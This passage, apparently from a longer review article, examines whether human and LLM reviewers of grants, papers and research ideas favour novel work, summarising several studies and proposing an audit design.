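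z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the expected count

A low z-score means a pair is unusual. A paper's novelty depends on its most unusual pairs (the 10th percentile of its z-scores), and its conventionality depends on its median z-score. A paper with a few unusual pairs in an otherwise ordinary reference list can therefore score high on both.

The journals accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 8.6. The average acceptance rate was 32 per cent. Conventional papers had a larger advantage, 19.9 points, although *Cell* accepted them less often.

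Much of the preference for novelty came from editors. Outside reviewers' recommendations had little relation to novelty in the combined data. But among papers with equally favourable reviews, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 points more often, and at *Cell* the gap was 18.1 points.

Missing papers are a weakness of this study. The researchers took reference lists from published versions, so they could include a rejected paper only if it later appeared somewhere and they found it. About half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions are missing. Suppose a journal accepts 20 of 100 novel papers and 20 of 100 familiar ones. If researchers can find 36 of the 80 rejected novel papers and 48 of the 80 rejected familiar ones, the acceptance rates will appear to be 36 and 29 per cent. The journal would seem to favour novelty even though it accepted both kinds of paper at the same rate. Nobody knows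 whether rejected novel papers were harder to find. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that novelty in the originally submitted manuscripts also predicted acceptance at *Cell*, but they could check this only for papers that also had a published version.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results are closer than they look. The journals' editors favoured novelty, but their outside reviewers, who did the same job as the grant evaluators, were roughly neutral about it. Both studies also suggest that moderate novelty does well, since grant scores rose with novelty up to a point and the journals favoured papers that combined novel and conventional elements.

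The remaining difference may arise because a proposal describes what someone hopes to find, while a paper has results. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers reject novel proposals but accept novel papers for this reason alone.

Suppose reviewers think a surprising hypothesis has a 10 per cent chance of being true and a familiar one a 60 per cent chance. The familiar proposal looks like the better one to fund. Both teams then get funding and obtain evidence that is 20 times as likely if their hypothesis is true as if it is false. This evidence raises the reviewers' estimate for the surprising hypothesis by 59 points, to 69 per cent, and for the familiar one by 37 points, to 97 per cent. A journal that wants to publish informative results will therefore prefer the surprising paper.

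Whether a preference is a bias also depends on the stated criteria. The grant evaluators were supposed to score impact, and their form did not include novelty. Scoring a novel proposal lower was a bias if its expected impact was as high as a familiar one's, but the study can't establish whether it was. Journals often ask for novelty, so when they favor novel work they may just be applying their own criteria.

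### Research ideas before and after the experiments

One way to check a judgment of novelty is to carry out the idea and have it reviewed again. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) began with reviews of the ideas alone. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each, on topics such as reducing bias or factual errors in LLMs. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied an idea on the same topic for each human idea. It generated 4,000 candidates per topic, of which about 5 per cent were distinct, and ranked them. Then 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing their source.

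The study also controlled for writing style. All ideas followed one template, with fields for the problem, the method, the experiments and a fallback plan. An LLM then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and the first author checked that the human proposals kept their content. In a small test, experts asked to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Reviewers still rated the AI ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible.

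In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea. They spent an average of 103 hours each and could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the finished papers and code, again without knowing whose ideas they were. The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

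| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The novelty score of the AI ideas fell by 1.05 points, significantly more than the 0.01-point drop for the human ideas. Afterwards the human ideas scored slightly higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance.

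Running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new, and any similar work published in the meantime would affect human ideas too. So at least one set of novelty scores must have reflected something other than novelty. The first reviewers may have mistaken an unfamiliar description for a new method. Or the later reviewers may have lowered all their scores because the results disappointed them, since the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by 1.88 points. Asking the later reviewers to score novelty before seeing any results would have helped separate these explanations.

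Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the drop is weak evidence about the ideas of current models, but it is better evidence about reviewers. Even experts who aren't told who wrote a proposal seem to have trouble judging the research from it, and for most measures the scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated.

### How LLM reviewers judge novelty

Earlier work summarised in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that LLM reviewers focus less on novelty than experts do and more on technical validity. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between GPT-5-mini and human reviewers on 1,441 conference papers. The human reviewers put more emphasis on the novelty of a study's design, while the model put more on empirical rigour. But a reviewer that rarely mentions novelty could still prefer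 new methods, so its verdicts need checking too.

In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) extracted statements about novelty from human and automated reviews of 600 papers submitted to three machine-learning conferences. SEA, a model fine-tuned on peer reviews, called the contribution novel in 83 per cent of these statements. Human reviewers did so in 62 per cent and another system, DeepReview, in 41 per cent. All three reviewed the same papers, so differences in the papers can't explain the gap. SEA and DeepReview differ from human reviewers in opposite directions, so these results don't show that LLM reviewers in general favour or dislike novelty.

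The exact percentages are uncertain. When researchers audited the extraction step, only 42 per cent of the supposed novelty claims had been extracted correctly, and most of the errors were statements that did not judge novelty. Some of the human reviews probably involved AI. The percentages also don't show how much calling a paper novel raised its score.

*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave LLMs only the sentences in which authors describe what is new about their paper, so it tests how models respond to a claim of novelty more than whether they can recognise a new method. It covers 1,684 papers from a 2023 language-processing conference and compares the models' positive, neutral and negative comments with those of human reviewers. GPT-4o made about as many positive comments as the human reviewers did, but fewer negative and more neutral ones. SEA-S, which is closely related to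 the SEA model in *PRISM*, made substantially more negative comments than the human reviewers did.

The two SEA models thus seem to lean in opposite directions. They are different versions and were given different tasks. *NovBench* requires models to sort their comments into positive, neutral and negative, and a model that has to fill a negative section will tend to produce criticism. Wu and colleagues noticed models forcing or even inventing criticisms.

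*NovBench* measures the match with human reviewers as

agreement = 1 − (sum of the differences between the shares) / 2

If people's comments are 60 per cent positive, 20 neutral and 20 negative, and a model's are 60, 35 and 5, the differences add up to 0.30 and the agreement is 0.85. Under the simplest prompt, GPT-4o reached 0.70 and GPT-5 only 0.48. A model could score high and still praise and criticise the wrong things, because the formula compares only the shares of positive, neutral and negative comments.

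Another *NovBench* measure, relevance, gives higher scores to comments that closely match the authors' own description of their work. GPT-4o scored 3.7 out of 5 and human reviewers scored 2.8. A model can do well on this measure by repeating the authors' claims without checking them. Most of the reviews are of accepted papers, so the human comments are probably kinder than those on ordinary submissions.

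### Why a literature search favours "novel"

A reviewer has to cite earlier work to call an idea old, but can call it novel if a search finds nothing. Suppose 60 of 100 claimed contributions already exist in the literature, and the reviewer's search finds the earlier work for 20 of those 60. The reviewer then accepts the other 80 claims as novel, although 40 of them aren't.

In *PRISM*, the automatic search recovered 34 per cent of the works that reviewers had cited, which is a realistic hit rate to expect. Auditors judged the evidence sufficient for only 17 per cent of the novelty claims. *PRISM* also scores how well the literature supports each claim, and claims that a paper was novel scored higher than other claims, regardless of who made them. SEA had the highest average score, 0.854 compared with 0.802 for human reviewers. Phan and colleagues attribute SEA's lead partly to its tendency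 to endorse novelty, which is easier to support than criticism.

A system's rules can strengthen this effect. *OpenNovelty*, by Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), extracts a paper's claimed contributions, searches for related work and compares the full texts. It labels a claim "cannot refute" if a retrieved paper doesn't provide enough evidence against it. If the system finds a refutation but can't match its quotations to the two papers, it changes the label to "cannot refute". Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because a false accusation harms authors more than a missed precedent does. The rule is sensible for a tool that helps reviewers, and they warn users that the label doesn't establish novelty. But a researcher who counted these labels as "novel" would overestimate how much work is new.

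*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) compared several systems' judgments of novelty with human judgments on 182 conference submissions. The shift columns show how often an assessment was more positive or more negative than the human one.

| Assessment by | Same conclusion | Positive shift | Negative shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afzal and colleagues' system | 75.3% | 16.3% | 3.0% |
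| Another human reviewer | 62.8% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepReviewer | 51.5% | 21.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenReviewer | 46.8% | 6.3% | 15.3% |
| Scideator | 22.4% | 0.0% | 20.5% |

The first system and DeepReviewer both search the literature, and both erred mostly on the positive side. Scideator, a tool for generating research ideas, also searches but erred only on the negative side. Searching therefore doesn't always lead to a generous verdict, and how a system interprets the results also matters. In *PRISM*, for example, DeepReview left novelty unclear in 35 per cent of its statements, which is often the right response to an empty search.

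Self-preference could have raised the 75.3 per cent figure, because GPT-4.1 wrote that system's assessments, condensed the human reviews into reference assessments and then judged whether the two matched. Human reviewers agreed with one another only 62.8 per cent of the time, so whether any system has made an error is often debatable.

Developers could measure the one-sided error directly by collecting papers whose reviewers identified a specific earlier work that undercut a claim of novelty, then counting how often the system finds that work. Zhang and colleagues plan a benchmark of this kind.

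### LLM-written papers and AI-assisted reviews

A paper by an LLM may contain a new idea in very familiar prose. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics as 100 human submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The current version of their study, *LLM-REVal*, uses GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewers. All three gave the LLM-written papers higher average scores, by 0.14 to 0.33 points on a ten-point scale. The writing system predicted the results in these papers instead of running real experiments, and Li and colleagues capped the predicted improvements at the size of those in the matching human paper.

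Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science then compared 15 pairs of papers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the human paper in 56.7 per cent of judgments and the LLM paper in 33.3 per cent. Each pair received two judgments, so the split was 17 to 10 with 3 ties, which could easily be due to chance.

These pairs were also not typical, because Li and colleagues chose the 15 with the largest score gaps in favour of the LLM paper, about 0.8 points on average. If the LLM reviewers' scores contain random errors, the pairs with the largest gaps tend to be those where the errors helped the LLM paper most. People would probably disagree with the LLM reviewers less often across all 100 pairs. Still, the check shows that a large lead in LLM scores does not guarantee that people will judge that paper to be better.

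Wording may account for much of the LLM-written papers' advantage. When an LLM polished 40 per cent of the text of human-written papers, with instructions to preserve the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a gain about as large as that advantage. This would fit a preference for familiar wording, like the one researchers have proposed to explain why judges favour their own model family, but it is not evidence of a preference for new methods.

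Another of the team's tests comes closer to measuring a preference for novelty. They matched papers about the risks or limitations of existing models with papers that proposed a new method and had received the same score from human reviewers. The three LLM reviewers gave the papers on risks or limitations scores that were 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. They may favor new methods over careful studies of what goes wrong with old ones. They may also penalize negative language, since human-written papers with more negative keywords in the abstract tended to get lower scores.

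LLMs also influence human reviews. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of ICLR reviews, at least 15.8 per cent of which were AI-assisted. Scores in those reviews were about 0.14 points higher than in human reviews of the same papers. This looks like general leniency, but it can still affect which papers are accepted if only some have an AI-assisted reviewer.

### Do later results vindicate the scores?

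*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) compared review scores with what happened to papers after publication. The correlation with citations after five years was 0.14 for human scores and 0.21 for scores from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Both the human reviewers and the model tended to give lower scores to disruptive papers, meaning those that later authors cite without also citing the earlier work those papers built on. The correlation between score and disruptiveness was −0.09 for the human reviewers and −0.21 for the model.

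These results suggest that the model favoured work that consolidates a field, but the effect is small. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in scores. The comparison with citations may also make the model look better than it is. Papers with five years of citations are old enough to have been in the model's training data, along with discussions of them, so the model may have recognised the famous ones.

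The study's figures for novelty are harder to interpret. Human scores had a correlation of −0.10 with the novelty measure, while most of the models had small positive correlations. Teplitskiy and colleagues used the same kind of z-score, in which low values mean unusual combinations, but reversed the scale so that high values meant novelty. If Akella and colleagues did not reverse it, people slightly favoured novel papers, while most of the models slightly favoured conventional ones.

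Citations are an imperfect standard because the people who cite papers belong to the same community as reviewers and may share their preferences. Novel work can also take longer to gain recognition. In the journal study, novel papers had slightly more citations after one year but fewer after five, and the five-year result depended on which controls the researchers used.

### How to audit a novelty preference

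A convincing audit would need work of known and equal quality. Forecasting competitions are a good source, because every team predicts the same data. Researchers could choose two entries that forecast hospital admissions equally well with similar resources, one using a new kind of neural network and the other an ordinary regression. Before the review, experts who aren't reviewers would classify the methods as new or familiar.

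Each entry would become a short report in a common template, without names, institutions or dates. One model would rewrite all the reports in the same style, and a person would check that no facts had changed. The researchers would then make four versions of every report, with standard or unfamiliar terms and with or without a claim to be the first. Each reviewer would see only one version of a report, chosen at random. The scores could then go into a regression:

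score = quality + a × new method + b × unfamiliar terms + c × claim to be new + leniency + noise

The weights b and c can be interpreted causally because they come from random changes to the same report. The weight a depends on how well the researchers matched the entries, so they would need to repeat the analysis with closer and looser matches.

Half of the reviewers would score reports only on accuracy and cost, and the other half would also score them on originality. If the first group gives new methods higher scores, that is a preference bias under the stated criteria. The second group can legitimately give new methods some advantage, but not a bonus for unfamiliar terms. Human and LLM reviewers should score the same reports, and the competition should be more recent than the models' training data.

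The audit would have to be fairly large. In the grant study, scores still varied with a standard deviation of 1.7 points after the researchers had removed the average differences between evaluators and between proposals. With that much noise, detecting an effect of half a point with 80 per cent power takes about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.7² / 0.5² ≈ 180

independent scores in each of the two groups. For the effect of a new method, those scores should also cover many different pairs of entries. Otherwise, one unusually good neural network could determine the result.

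Researchers can also check for bias by comparing review scores with later results. If reviewers are biased against new methods, a new method has to be better than a familiar one to get the same score. Among projects with equal scores, those with new methods should then do better on average, for example when hospitals use them the following year. Researchers would also have to follow rejected projects, because a few successes among the accepted ones are not enough to work out how many good ideas the reviewers turned down. A funder could make this possible by awarding some grants by lottery, regardless of score.
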